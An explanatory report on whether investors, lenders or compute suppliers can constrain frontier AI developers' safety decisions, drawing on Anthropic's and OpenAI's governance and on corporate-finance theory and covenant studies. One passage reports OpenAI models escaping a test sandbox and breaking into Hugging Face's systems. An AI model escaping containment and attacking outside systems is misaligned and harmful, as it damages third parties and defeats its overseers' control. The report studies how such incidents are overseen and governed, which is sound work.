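# Can funding or compute-budget conditions constrain a frontier AI developer's discretion over its decisions?

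## What funding and compute conditions are, and who decides at a frontier developer

A funding condition is a term that makes money depend on an event, a review or an approval. A compute budget limits how much computing power ("compute", mostly specialised chips in data centres) a company may use, or sets how the company divides it between uses. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They need enormous amounts of money and chips, but they make most of their important safety decisions themselves. Funding conditions and compute budgets matter for AI safety because they might give whoever can provide or withhold the money or chips (the resource holder) some influence over those decisions.

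An investor might promise a developer $30 billion in three equal instalments, or tranches, and pay the second only once an outside reviewer has approved the safety plan for a large training run. If the reviewer rejects the plan and the developer then fixes it or drops the run, the condition is binding, meaning that it has made the developer decide differently than it would have alone. The developer could instead pay for the run from cash it already holds. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, according to Mint's account of its stock market filing. The developer could also raise the money from somebody else, which is its outside option, or take chips from another project, since money and most compute are fungible, meaning that they can be moved freely from one use to another. Or it could ask the investor for a waiver, a decision not to enforce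 the condition, and an investor that has already put in $10 billion may well agree. How far conditions limit the developer's discretion, the range of decisions it can take without anyone else's consent, depends largely on how many of these alternatives it has.

### The decisions at stake

The relevant decisions are starting or continuing a training run, using a model inside the company, releasing it to customers, and spending on safety and security. They differ a good deal in the resources they require from outside the company.

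A resource holder has the most to withhold when a developer plans a training run larger than any before it, because such a run will often need chips that the developer doesn't yet have. Continuing a run, or starting one of ordinary size, may need no new resources. In August 2026 OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By the end of the month it had restarted its largest run, having made both decisions itself.

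Internal use also takes compute, but by then the developer has already trained the model and has the chips in place. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes OpenAI's limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. Staff saw failures that the tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It did not need a new funding round to start using the model or to restore access.

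Some of the most serious safety decisions on record cost little. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, has reconstructed what the staff did beforehand. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to a test under way and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. None of these choices required new money or chips, so a condition on the next round of funding would not have applied.

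Releasing a model depends only partly on new funding or compute. Serving more customers takes more compute, but a developer can start with the capacity it has, and sales bring in revenue. A successful release may leave the developer less dependent on those who supply its funding and compute.

Safety and security draw on the same money and compute as a developer's other work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI extended the automated monitoring of its models. The monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute (the compute used to run trained models) that it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI also said that securing its research environments had come at great cost and delayed frontier research. Withholding compute may therefore not make a developer safer, because the developer chooses what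 to cut and could cut the monitoring.

### Four forms of condition

A gate withholds the resource until the developer has met the condition, as with the safety review before the second tranche. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI took the position that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. That requirement would be a gate on compute if whoever allots the chips withheld them until the documentation was ready.

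A penalty applies if the developer breaks the terms after receiving the resource. For example, a lender might raise the interest rate on a loan after the borrower releases a model without the tests it had promised. A cap sets a limit, for instance on the compute that any single training run may use. An earmarked share reserves part of the resource for one purpose, such as a tenth of all compute for safety research. OpenAI's monitoring bill is the running cost of a rule about what to monitor and would shrink if the company found a cheaper monitor, so it only slightly resembles an earmark.

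These forms place different demands on the resource holder. Under a gate, the developer gets nothing until the resource holder acts. To apply a penalty, the resource holder has to discover the breach and then act against a company in which its own money is tied up. A cap requires someone to meter the compute and notice when the developer splits one big run into two. The main difficulty with an earmark is defining what counts, because much of the work on making models reliable is both safety research and product development, and the developer does the accounting.

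### Where the resource holder stands

Investors, lenders and cloud providers are outside the company, and their power over a decision is limited to what their contracts give them. A government is also outside the company and can attach terms to a grant or purchase, but it can legislate too, so a developer that rejects its terms may risk more than losing the grant or sale.

A resource holder can also be someone inside the developer, such as a board that approves the budget or an executive who divides the chips between teams. Insiders can see far more than an investor can and can act the same day, but they can change their own rules just as quickly.

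Funding a developer does not by itself give an investor a control right, meaning a legal power to decide or veto, such as a board seat or a vote. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company and OpenAI's nonprofit parent held 26% after the October 2025 restructuring, yet the nonprofit appoints every director. Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the price of its November 2026 share offering. They receive Class N stock, which has no general voting rights. An investor in this position has to obtain any say over safety by contract.

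### Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company under Delaware law with a stated public purpose alongside profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* quotes that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity." The board must balance it against the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported that Anthropic warned investors the purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The warning appeared in its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The duty to balance these interests allows directors to make a costly safety decision but doesn't oblige them to make any particular one.

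Two special shares determine who elects those directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share. The trust is designed to have five independent trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Its share elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and the trust can also remove them. The trust does not manage the company day to day and cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this in 2023 for TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and the S-1 gives the trust no such power. Trustees who object to a training run have to act through the directors they elect.

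The seven co-founders hold the other special share, Class F, through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. A majority of the seven directs how it votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so four people can decide most of what comes before the shareholders. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and read the S-1 closely, notes that the founders keep their 50.1% even if Anthropic issues more ordinary (Class A) shares. Founders normally lose control gradually as they sell equity, but under this arrangement a new investor gets no closer to a majority, however much it invests.

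The trust has a majority on the board and is supposed to check the founders, but on Zvi's reading of the S-1, the founders can overrule it if enough employees side with them. Employees other than the co-founders are to get a further class of stock, Class E, which votes only on special matters and gives no claim on the company's value. An employee's voting weight in that class depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Public shareholders cannot outvote either the founders or the trust. Zvi also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not like an AI safety body, which could affect how often it would want to object.

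Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. In December 2026, executives and a board decide whether to train or release a model, and the founders, who include the chief executive and the president, are backed by the shareholder vote. The share structure gives no outside investor a vote on a particular training run or release. Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share and Class E both lapse, and Zvi expects the trust to run the company from then on.

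### OpenAI

OpenAI has two boards, one for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and one for the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, which is a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. This arrangement dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI restructure in return for commitments. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. This rule is stricter, at least in wording, than the balancing that Anthropic's directors do.

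The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The computer scientist Zico Kolter chairs the committee, which was a panel of four when Fortune (2025) profiled it. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who had run alignment research at OpenAI and later evaluated frontier models for the US government.

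Most decisions start below the committee. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 rules for dangerous capabilities, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees the result. Kolter testified in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that there had been no pushback.

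That is decent evidence that the power is real, though the reasons for the two delays are not public. Not For Private Gain, the coalition that reported the testimony, still has concerns about the committee. The members are part-time, and the coalition found no public sign that they have dedicated staff. It is not known whether anyone told them about the earlier sandbox failures before the models reached Hugging Face. OpenAI also has not published what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. The committee can clearly stop a release, but its authority to stop a training run or have a model switched off inside the company is much less certain.

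The two boards also consist largely of the same people. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from November 2026, counts only two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and Christiano, who are not also on the company's board, and calls the overlap a structural conflict of interest. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid fragmented governance, and perhaps it does. But when the Foundation considers whether to hold back a product, most of its directors are also directors of the company that wants to sell it.

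### How a condition differs from a ban or a veto

The committee can veto a release, and OpenAI cannot override that veto by giving up money. A legal ban is meant to work the same way, although if the only sanction is a small fine, the fine is almost a price for releasing the model.

A condition on resources leaves the decision with the developer, but it can make refusing more expensive or make some options infeasible. How much the same clause constrains a developer depends on what other resources that developer has or can get. Suppose the developer whose safety plan failed can borrow the missing $10 billion elsewhere for an extra $300 million in interest. Refusing to fix the plan then means paying the extra interest and facing some embarrassment, which a company in a hurry might gladly accept. If nobody else will lend and the developer has no cash or spare chips, refusing means giving up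 the whole run, and the condition works almost like a veto.

Funding conditions are the weaker instrument, but an investor can write one into its next contract without waiting for a legislature or persuading the developer to reorganise its board. The condition can also cover decisions that use no new resources, such as how the developer tests models and uses them internally, by tying the next tranche to the developer's conduct since the last one. This works only if the developer still needs the next tranche and the investor finds out what happened inside the company. The second requirement is hard to meet, because even the developer may not know promptly. In July 2026 OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, which had already gone to the police by then.

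## Theory: when withholding resources changes a decision

Suppose a developer has promised an investor not to release a model before an outside safety review, and is now tempted to release it anyway. If the investor finds out, it can refuse to pay the next tranche. The developer will compare what it expects to lose with what it expects to gain, and the penalty is binding when

d × w × (1 − s) × R > G

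R is the resource's value to the developer, and s is the share of that value the developer could replace from elsewhere. The chance that the resource holder notices the breach is d, and the chance that it then withholds the resource is w. G is the developer's gain from going ahead. This is an ordinary expected-value calculation, and economists have spent decades studying what makes each term large or small, though nearly always with profit rather than safety in mind.

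Let R be $35 billion and let the early release be worth $5 billion. If the developer could replace 60% of the value elsewhere, and the investor has an even chance of noticing and an even chance of acting if it notices, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $35 billion, or $3.5 billion. This is less than the early release is worth, so the developer releases the model. If the developer could replace none of the value and both chances rise to 0.9, the expected loss is about $28 billion and it waits for the review. These numbers and the variations on them below are only illustrations.

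| Case | d | w | s | Expected loss | Stops a $5 billion release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement, good outside options | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | $3.5 billion | No |
| Weak enforcement, no outside option | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $8.8 billion | Yes |
| Strong enforcement, good outside options | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | $11.3 billion | Yes |
| Strong enforcement, no outside option | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | $28.4 billion | Yes |
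| Strong enforcement, almost everything replaceable | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | $1.4 billion | No |

Because d, w and 1 − s are multiplied together, the expected loss can be much smaller than R. If each is one half, the developer expects to lose only an eighth of R.

R is also usually much smaller than the sum in the contract. An investor who pays in $35 billion receives shares worth about as much, so a developer that doesn't get the money loses only the extra profit or progress it would have made with it. If replacing a missing $10 billion costs only $300 million in extra interest, (1 − s) × R is $300 million. Even with d and w at 0.9, the threat to withhold the $10 billion costs the developer an expected $243 million.

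### How a gate changes the arithmetic

With a gate, nobody has to discover a breach afterwards, and the accuracy of the review takes the place of d. Let a be the chance that the reviewer rejects an unsafe plan, and f the chance that the reviewer wrongly rejects a safe one. A developer that does all the safety work still runs the risk f, so its reason to do the work depends on the gap between the two, and the gate binds when

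(a − f) × w × (1 − s) × R > G

where G is now what the developer would save by submitting the unsafe plan. Suppose the reviewer rejects 80% of unsafe plans and 20% of safe ones, the holder stands by a rejection nine times in ten, and s is again 0.6. The expected loss is about $7.6 billion, which is enough. A reviewer who approves everything creates no gap at all, and neither does one who rejects everything. Rejecting everything does keep the resource from the developer, but it gives the developer no reason to make its plans safer.

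A gate probably also raises w, because the investor only has to hold on to its money. The drawback is delay, which affects careful developers too and gives them a reason to look for funding with fewer conditions.

Both formulas treat their terms as independent, but a very profitable release attracts new investors, which raises s, and enriches the existing ones, which lowers w. The threat to withhold resources may therefore be weakest when the developer has the most to gain from the release. The formulas also cover only one decision at a time. A developer can lose a tranche only once, so after one breach it has less reason to avoid the next. G can include things that are hard to price, such as being first, and it can be negative for a developer that wanted the review anyway. The formulas include harm to the public only if the developer also loses something from it, so a condition can bind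 without making anyone safer.

### Cash and outside options

The Modigliani–Miller theorem of 1958 is a useful extreme case. Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, paraphrases it as saying that in an ideal world, without taxes or problems of incentives and information, how a firm pays for a project makes no difference. Any project worth more than it costs can be funded on fair terms, so s is 1 for every profitable project, and an investor who attached an unwelcome safety condition would lose the deal. Conditions can affect a firm's decisions only because real capital markets fall short of this ideal, and the theories that follow are largely about how.

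A company can most easily escape an investor's conditions by not needing the investor's money. Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that a company that funds projects from its own earnings avoids the scrutiny that comes with raising new capital. He was concerned with free cash flow, the cash left after a company has funded every project that earns more than its cost of capital. Managers may want to keep this cash instead of paying it out because a larger company brings them more power and usually more pay.

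Jensen's main case was the oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28% of the total for the 200 leading firms in one survey. They kept spending heavily on exploration, although estimates of the return ranged from less than 60 to 90 cents on the dollar. They also bought retailers and makers of office equipment, mostly with poor results. Because the companies did not need to raise money, investors had no funding to withhold, and managers cut back only in response to takeovers or the threat of them.

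Jensen's remedy was debt, which reduces the cash that managers can spend at their discretion. A company that borrows and pays the proceeds to its shareholders commits its future cash to interest payments, and its lenders can take it to bankruptcy court if it doesn't pay. A promise of higher dividends is weaker, since managers can cut dividends later.

He made an exception for fast-growing companies that have large, profitable projects and no free cash flow. These companies have to raise money regularly, and each time investors can judge the company and its plans. A frontier developer that spends more than it earns fits this description, so R should be high for it, at least until its revenue catches up or it raises enough at once to last a few years. But investors are judging the likely return, and they have no particular reason to ask about a training run's safety unless an accident would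 cost them money.

The same funding clause can bind in one year and not in the next. In *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, Bolton (2014) describes a model he built with Hui Chen and Neng Wang, in which a firm's behavior depends mainly on its ratio of cash to capital. When the ratio is very high, the firm behaves as if it faced no financial constraint. When it is low, the firm invests too little, may sell assets cheaply, and raises expensive outside money as a last resort. A developer that foresees a difficult safety review could therefore raise money well in advance, before anyone raises concerns.

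The second way to escape a funder's conditions is to get the money from another funder. Bolton calls this problem non-exclusivity, meaning that a borrower may be able to borrow from new lenders without the consent of the old ones. Lenders try to prevent this with covenants, which are promises in the loan contract that give the lender new rights if the borrower breaks them. But a lender has to monitor the borrower continuously to enforce a covenant, and the covenant is a right against the borrower only. If the borrower takes a second loan anyway, the first lender can sue the borrower, but in a bankruptcy it can't enforce the covenant against the new lender.

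A registered claim on particular assets (a lien) is stronger because it also holds against third parties. A lender with a lien on a developer's chips can be fairly sure that no later lender will take them first. The lien protects the loan but does little for a safety condition, since the developer can still raise money by selling shares to someone else.

If every large funder imposed the same condition, s would fall to almost zero. Each funder could then win the deal by quietly dropping the condition, so the arrangement would need some way to prevent this.

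### Whether the holder carries out the threat

The promise of future money can discipline a company even when its funder sees little of what happens inside it. *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) models a firm whose earnings are private information, so it could claim to have earned nothing and keep everything. The lender cannot prove otherwise, but it can make the next loan depend on repayment of the last one. A firm that could keep $10 million by not repaying would do better to repay if the next loan were worth $12 million to it, but not if that loan were worth only $8 million.

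A safety condition on a later tranche relies on the same incentive, but it works only if the developer wants that tranche more than whatever it would gain from a breach. The investor has nothing left to withhold after paying the last tranche, and a contract that pays out most of the money early loses its influence over the developer early.

Bolton and Scharfstein also pointed out that if a firm loses its funding after a bad year, its rivals have a reason to cause one, for instance by cutting prices until the firm fails. The best contract then softens the threat to cut funding somewhat, even though this weakens discipline. Safety reviews could create a similar problem. A competitor that knows a failed review would cost a developer $10 billion has a motive to supply the reviewer with accusations, and a holder that expects this will be slower to act on them.

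Even a holder that knows about a breach may not find it worthwhile to act. In Hart's example, a firm has earned 50, which its manager would like to keep as a reserve for bad times. A shareholder with full control could seize the money, but stepping in costs 18 in time and effort. The manager therefore pays out 10, just enough to make stepping in not worthwhile, and keeps 40. If the firm also owes 20 to a short-term lender, who has the same cost of stepping in but can recover it from the firm, the manager pays the lender in full.

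Shareholders and lenders behave differently because shareholders will eventually share in whatever stays inside the firm and lenders won't. Hart calls shareholders soft and creditors tough. A shareholder in a frontier developer would similarly profit from a risky release and might prefer not to look closely at how it came about. A lender gains nothing from the release beyond the safety of its loan. But lenders are tough to protect repayment, and one who is confident of being repaid may see a broken safety promise only as a chance to charge a fee for a waiver.

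Money already spent is another reason for a funder not to withhold more. The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that state firms in socialist economies ran up losses because they knew the state would cover them, a condition economists call a soft budget constraint. Most explanations for why the state did so were political, such as a government's fear of unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a profit-seeking bank can end up in the same position as the state.

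In their model, a good project finishes in one period and a poor one needs two. The entrepreneur knows which kind she has, but the bank finds out only after paying for the first period. Suppose each period costs $10 billion and a finished poor project returns $14 billion. No bank would knowingly start a poor project, since it loses $6 billion overall. But once the bank has spent the first $10 billion, it pays for the second period too, because stopping would lose the whole $10 billion, while spending another $10 billion brings back $14 billion. The entrepreneur benefits personally from a finished project and foresees that the bank will keep paying, so she applies for the loan even though her project is poor.

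An investor that has paid the first tranche of a large AI investment is in much the same position as the bank. Before signing, it may sincerely intend to withhold the rest if the developer fails its safety review. After a failure, the money already paid matters to the decision only because it has created something worth finishing, and another $10 billion may look like a good investment. A developer that expects this has little reason to fear that the investor will withhold the money.

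Dewatripont and Maskin's solution is to split the funding. Suppose the first bank has only $10 billion, so a second bank would have to finance completion. The first bank's monitoring makes the project more valuable, but the second bank can't observe it and must be promised part of the return. The first bank therefore keeps less of what its effort produces, and monitors less. If this lowers the expected return from $14 billion to $9 billion, nobody will put in the second $10 billion. The threat to stop is now credible, and owners of poor projects don't apply. Maskin (1996) later judged the decentralised economies of the West far less prone to soft budget constraints than Eastern Europe had been, though not immune.

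But split funding also ends good projects that take a long time to pay off, and it may not suit frontier AI very well. The second bank holds back because it expects a poor return. If a project is profitable but unsafe, a second investor may gladly take over, so having many funders could raise both w for each funder and s.

### Control that shifts with events

A contract can also transfer control over decisions instead of withholding money. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything that might happen. The parties can still settle in advance who will decide.

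Hart explains their reasoning with an entrepreneur who holds 10% of a project's cash flows and also gets a private benefit worth $100 from keeping it going, perhaps satisfaction or reputation. Suppose continuing would lose $200. The entrepreneur and the investor would be better off overall if the project stopped, and the investor would stop it, but the entrepreneur would continue because the private benefit exceeds a $20 share of the loss. If continuing would lose only $80, the two would be better off overall if the project continued, but the investor would still stop it because she gives no weight to the private benefit.

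So the contract should give the investor control in some events and leave it with the entrepreneur in others, while ensuring that the investor still expects to recover her money. Ordinary debt does this roughly, since the lender gains power only when the borrower defaults, and many venture capital contracts do it in more detail. Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that Aghion and Bolton's main result about such arrangements holds only under an additional condition.

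A developer and an investor could agree that the investor gets a veto over training runs after a serious security failure. One difficulty with using such an agreement for safety is that a court has to be able to check whether the triggering event happened. A court can check whether a payment was missed or a drug was approved, but not whether a model has become too dangerous to train further. The contract therefore has to refer to something simpler, such as a named reviewer's signature, and its value then depends on how reliable the reviewer is.

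The other, more basic one is that Hart's investor cares only about money, his entrepreneur cares about money and private benefits, and neither considers the losses of third parties. If a release would earn both of them billions and expose the public to a serious risk, giving the investor control would not change the decision. Transferring control helps only if the party that receives it would bear some of the harm, through legal liability or a fall in the value of its shares, or is a government or charity that cares about the public for its own sake.

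The parties can also renegotiate. When continuing the project would lose $80 and the investor has control, she would lose $72 by letting it continue, while the entrepreneur would gain $92. If the entrepreneur paid her an amount between $72 and $92, both would be better off and the project would continue. Hart notes that with perfect renegotiation, the initial allocation of control would not affect the decision. The allocation matters in the model because the entrepreneur has no money to buy the investor's consent.

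That assumption suits a start-up with no cash, but not a company with as much as Anthropic. According to Bolton, the model even implies that an entrepreneur under investor control may do well to build up cash to win the investor over. A rich developer's penalty may therefore be the price of a waiver, which will lie between the holder's loss from the breach and what going ahead is worth to the developer. If the holder loses nothing from the breach, the price could be very low.

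### Reviewers who depend on the developer

Requiring a reviewer's approval does little to constrain a developer if the reviewer knows only what the developer has passed on. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but both have to spend effort to learn which projects are good. If the superior has learned enough, she chooses the project herself. Otherwise she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because the proposal is on average better than doing nothing and she might pick something worse on her own.

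Suppose a reviewer has time to understand 20 of every 100 proposals, while the developer understands its own projects in 90 of every 100 cases. The reviewer decides 20 cases on her own knowledge. In 72 of the other 80, the developer proposes its favourite project and she approves it. In the remaining eight, neither side knows enough to go ahead. If the two would agree about half the time, she approves 36 projects that she would not have chosen had she understood them.

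Such a reviewer catches an unsafe plan only when she happens to have studied it, so a is about 0.2. She makes no false rejections, so f is zero. Her formal powers are unchanged, but with w at 0.9 and s at 0.6 as before, the gate's expected cost to a careless developer is about $2.5 billion, half the amount needed to stop the $5 billion release.

Aghion and Tirole list several circumstances that shift real authority towards the subordinate. The superior may have too many matters to oversee, or a decision may be too urgent to allow a separate investigation. Company directors who first become involved when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it. Authority also shifts when oversight is divided among several superiors who must all agree before they can intervene. A reviewer who receives a thick safety file a week before a planned release, and shares the decision with two other investors,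 faces all three problems.

A superior's formal authority can reduce how much a subordinate tells her. When their aims differ widely, he has reason to withhold information for fear of how she will use it. When their aims are close, being subordinate may encourage him to share more. A tough gate could therefore make a developer more guarded with its reviewer, at least where the contract doesn't give the reviewer her own access to information.

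In the model, an uninformed superior approves the subordinate's favourite project because she expects it to benefit her. This may not carry over to safety. A reviewer who thinks an unsafe release would be far worse than a delayed safe one will refuse when she is uninformed, so the developer has to produce evidence she can check for herself. This is a strong argument for making the developer prove safety instead of making the reviewer prove danger. That arrangement works best when the reviewer gains nothing from the release, which rules out most investors.

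### Measured and unmeasured safety work

A condition has to refer to something observable, such as a test score, a completed audit or a number of staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which only some parts are easy to measure. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores will spend more time on what is tested and less on curiosity or clear thinking, which the tests don't cover. If the neglected parts matter enough, the employer does better to pay a fixed wage, even though some of the work can be measured well and the employee would respond strongly to those measures.

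Suppose a developer has 100 people working on safety. Half of them improve its results on standard tests, and the other half look for failures that nobody has yet written a test for. An investor will provide $10 billion only if the developer passes the tests. The developer moves 30 people from the search to the tests, passes easily and gets the money. The condition changed how the developer used its staff, but the company may now be worse at finding the failures that matter most.

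Larger sums make this worse because they strengthen the incentive to focus on whatever the condition measures. The problem is less severe when one kind of work helps with the other, for instance if people who run the standard tests happen to find new failures along the way. A developer could also separate the jobs by keeping a team for open-ended investigation whose budget does not depend on anybody's score. An investor could pay for access to the developer's records and staff instead of for results, although a developer can formally grant access and still be unhelpful.

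### When a required share changes nothing

Requiring a certain amount of effort avoids the need to judge results. For example, a rule might require a developer to devote 5% of its compute to safety. If the developer already devotes 6%, the rule changes nothing. A 10% rule would shift only four percentage points of compute, because the developer would have devoted the first six to safety anyway. If the developer also relabels three points' worth of product reliability work as safety research, only one point of compute changes use.

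In general, the shift equals the required share minus the share the developer would have spent anyway, minus the share it relabels, or zero if the result is negative. The share it would have spent without the rule is hard to know. Suppose the developer spending 6% had planned to let its share fall to 3% as its data centres grew. The 5% rule has no effect at first, but a few years later it keeps two percentage points of a much larger total in safety work. A floor below current spending can therefore be worth having if the holder expects the developer's priorities to change.

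Earmarked money works the same way. If an investor gives $1 billion for safety research to a developer that had already budgeted $2 billion for it, the developer can use the gift to pay for half of the existing plan and spend the $1 billion this frees up on a larger model. The whole gift goes to safety, as the contract requires, but total safety spending stays at $2 billion.

Fungibility also weakens threats to withhold resources. Suppose a developer's compute is worth $350 billion to it in total, and a supplier threatens to withdraw a tenth of that compute. The developer will give up the work it values least. If that work is a collection of minor experiments worth $5 billion, then R is $5 billion, not $35 billion. The training run that worried the supplier is probably among the last things the developer would cut.

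To stop a particular run, a supplier would have to withdraw so much compute that too little remained for the run, or control something the run cannot do without. The second is easier when compute is less interchangeable than usual. A very large run needs many connected chips at once, and spare capacity scattered across other sites may not be a substitute.

### Necessary conditions and actual sizes

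If any one of d, w, 1 − s and R is zero, the penalty is zero, however large the others are. A contract therefore imposes no penalty if the investor has excellent inspection rights but will never use them, or is determined but has no way to inspect. The theory alone is enough to reject a proposal that neglects one of the terms.

The theory is much less useful for estimating how large the terms are. Bolton, who built several of these models, complains that they give practitioners no method for calculating anything. He finds private benefits a somewhat vague concept and says that modellers impose limits on what a contract can enforce in a rather arbitrary way. Nobody can derive from such a model whether w is 0.1 or 0.9 for an investor that already has $10 billion in a frontier developer. Estimating w requires records of what lenders and investors did when companies broke their promises.

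## Statistical studies of lenders and venture investors

US public companies have to disclose when they breach a loan covenant (a promise to the lender), so economists can study thousands of breaches. Most of these covenants concern financial ratios. A loan might require the borrower to keep its net worth (what it owns minus what it owes) above $1 billion. A breach lets the lender demand immediate repayment of the whole loan, even if the borrower has never missed a payment.

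### Firms on either side of a threshold

Companies usually breach covenants because business is going badly, and they would probably have invested less anyway, so comparing them with companies that didn't breach doesn't isolate the effect of the breach. *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) therefore uses a regression discontinuity design, which focuses on what happens at the covenant threshold. A firm with a net worth of $1.05 billion is much like one with $0.95 billion, but if both have promised to stay above $1 billion, only the second has given its lender the right to call in the loan. If investment drops suddenly at the threshold, instead of declining gradually as net worth falls, the lender's new right is the most likely cause.

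The data cover loans to US companies from 1994 to 2005. One group of 1,100 firms had covenants on net worth, and another of 499 had covenants on the ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts. About a third of the firms breached at some point. Before any adjustment, firms in breach invested 39% less than the others in the first group and 26% less in the second. After Chava and Roberts accounted for the firms' prospects, cash flow and distance from the threshold, investment fell after a breach by about 1% of a firm's capital per quarter, or 13% of its usual investment. The estimate barely changed when they used only firms within 20% of the threshold. So lenders did change what companies invested, but the firms' own troubles seem to explain half or more of the raw difference.

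The cuts also varied widely around the average. Firms that breached loan terms with a new lender cut investment by 1.7% of capital per quarter, while those with a long-standing lender cut it by only 0.2%. The cut was 2.3% when a single bank had made the loan and 0.3% when a large group of banks had. A frontier developer that borrows billions will usually need many lenders and will want to borrow from them again, so the smaller figures are probably the better guide.

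Among firms in breach, those with large cash holdings cut investment by 2.1% of capital and those with little cash by 0.2%, which complicates the idea that cash protects a company from its funders. Chava and Roberts connect this to Jensen's argument that managers with spare cash tend to waste it, so lenders have more waste to stop. The reason may also be legal, because a lender that can call in a loan has a claim on cash the borrower already holds, whereas an investor who withholds a tranche controls only the new money. Cash is therefore better protection against a withheld tranche than against a called loan. A company with more cash than debt is still well protected, because it could repay the loan. The typical loan in these samples was only $20 million to $25 million.

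### Spending limits in loan contracts

Lenders can also limit investment directly. In *Creditor Control Rights and Firm Investment Policy* (2006, an early version of a 2009 article), Nini, Smith and Sufi examined 3,720 loan agreements between banks and public companies. They found that 32% capped the borrower's capital spending (on buildings and equipment, for example). After a firm breached a financial covenant, its chance of having such a cap rose by 14 percentage points.

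Across 483 loan agreements that capped spending, nearly 30% of firms went on to spend just below the cap, by no more than 1% of their assets, and only 10% spent just above it. The results were clearest for firms whose previous loan had no cap. Before the new agreement, almost half of them were spending more than the lender was about to allow. Afterwards, fewer than 10% exceeded the cap, and over 60% were within two points below it.

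Many firms spend just under the cap in their loan contract, which is some of the best evidence that a condition on money can be binding. Lenders tend to impose caps after bad results, when a firm might cut its spending anyway, but bad results alone would not bring so many firms so close to their particular caps. A cap on what a developer may spend on one training run could plausibly work the same way. It would need a careful definition, because a developer that rents its chips from a cloud provider may have little capital spending to cap.

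### What lenders do after a breach

*Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009), a draft of an article published in 2012, covers a wider range of decisions than the same economists' earlier work. They followed 8,945 US firms from 1997 to 2008 and identified 4,412 breaches by firms that had reported none in the previous year. Lenders almost always waived these breaches but often demanded concessions in return. When Digital Generation Systems breached a limit on its debt in 2005, its lenders cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, added a percentage point to the interest rate and halved the capital spending they allowed. The company was not close to bankruptcy, and its cash flow was very strong the following year.

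The average firm's assets grew by 10% in the year before a breach and shrank by 6% in the year after. Spending on acquisitions and equipment also fell, as did debt. Some of these declines would have happened without the lenders, but much of the effect remained when Nini and colleagues compared the firms with others whose results had deteriorated in similar ways.

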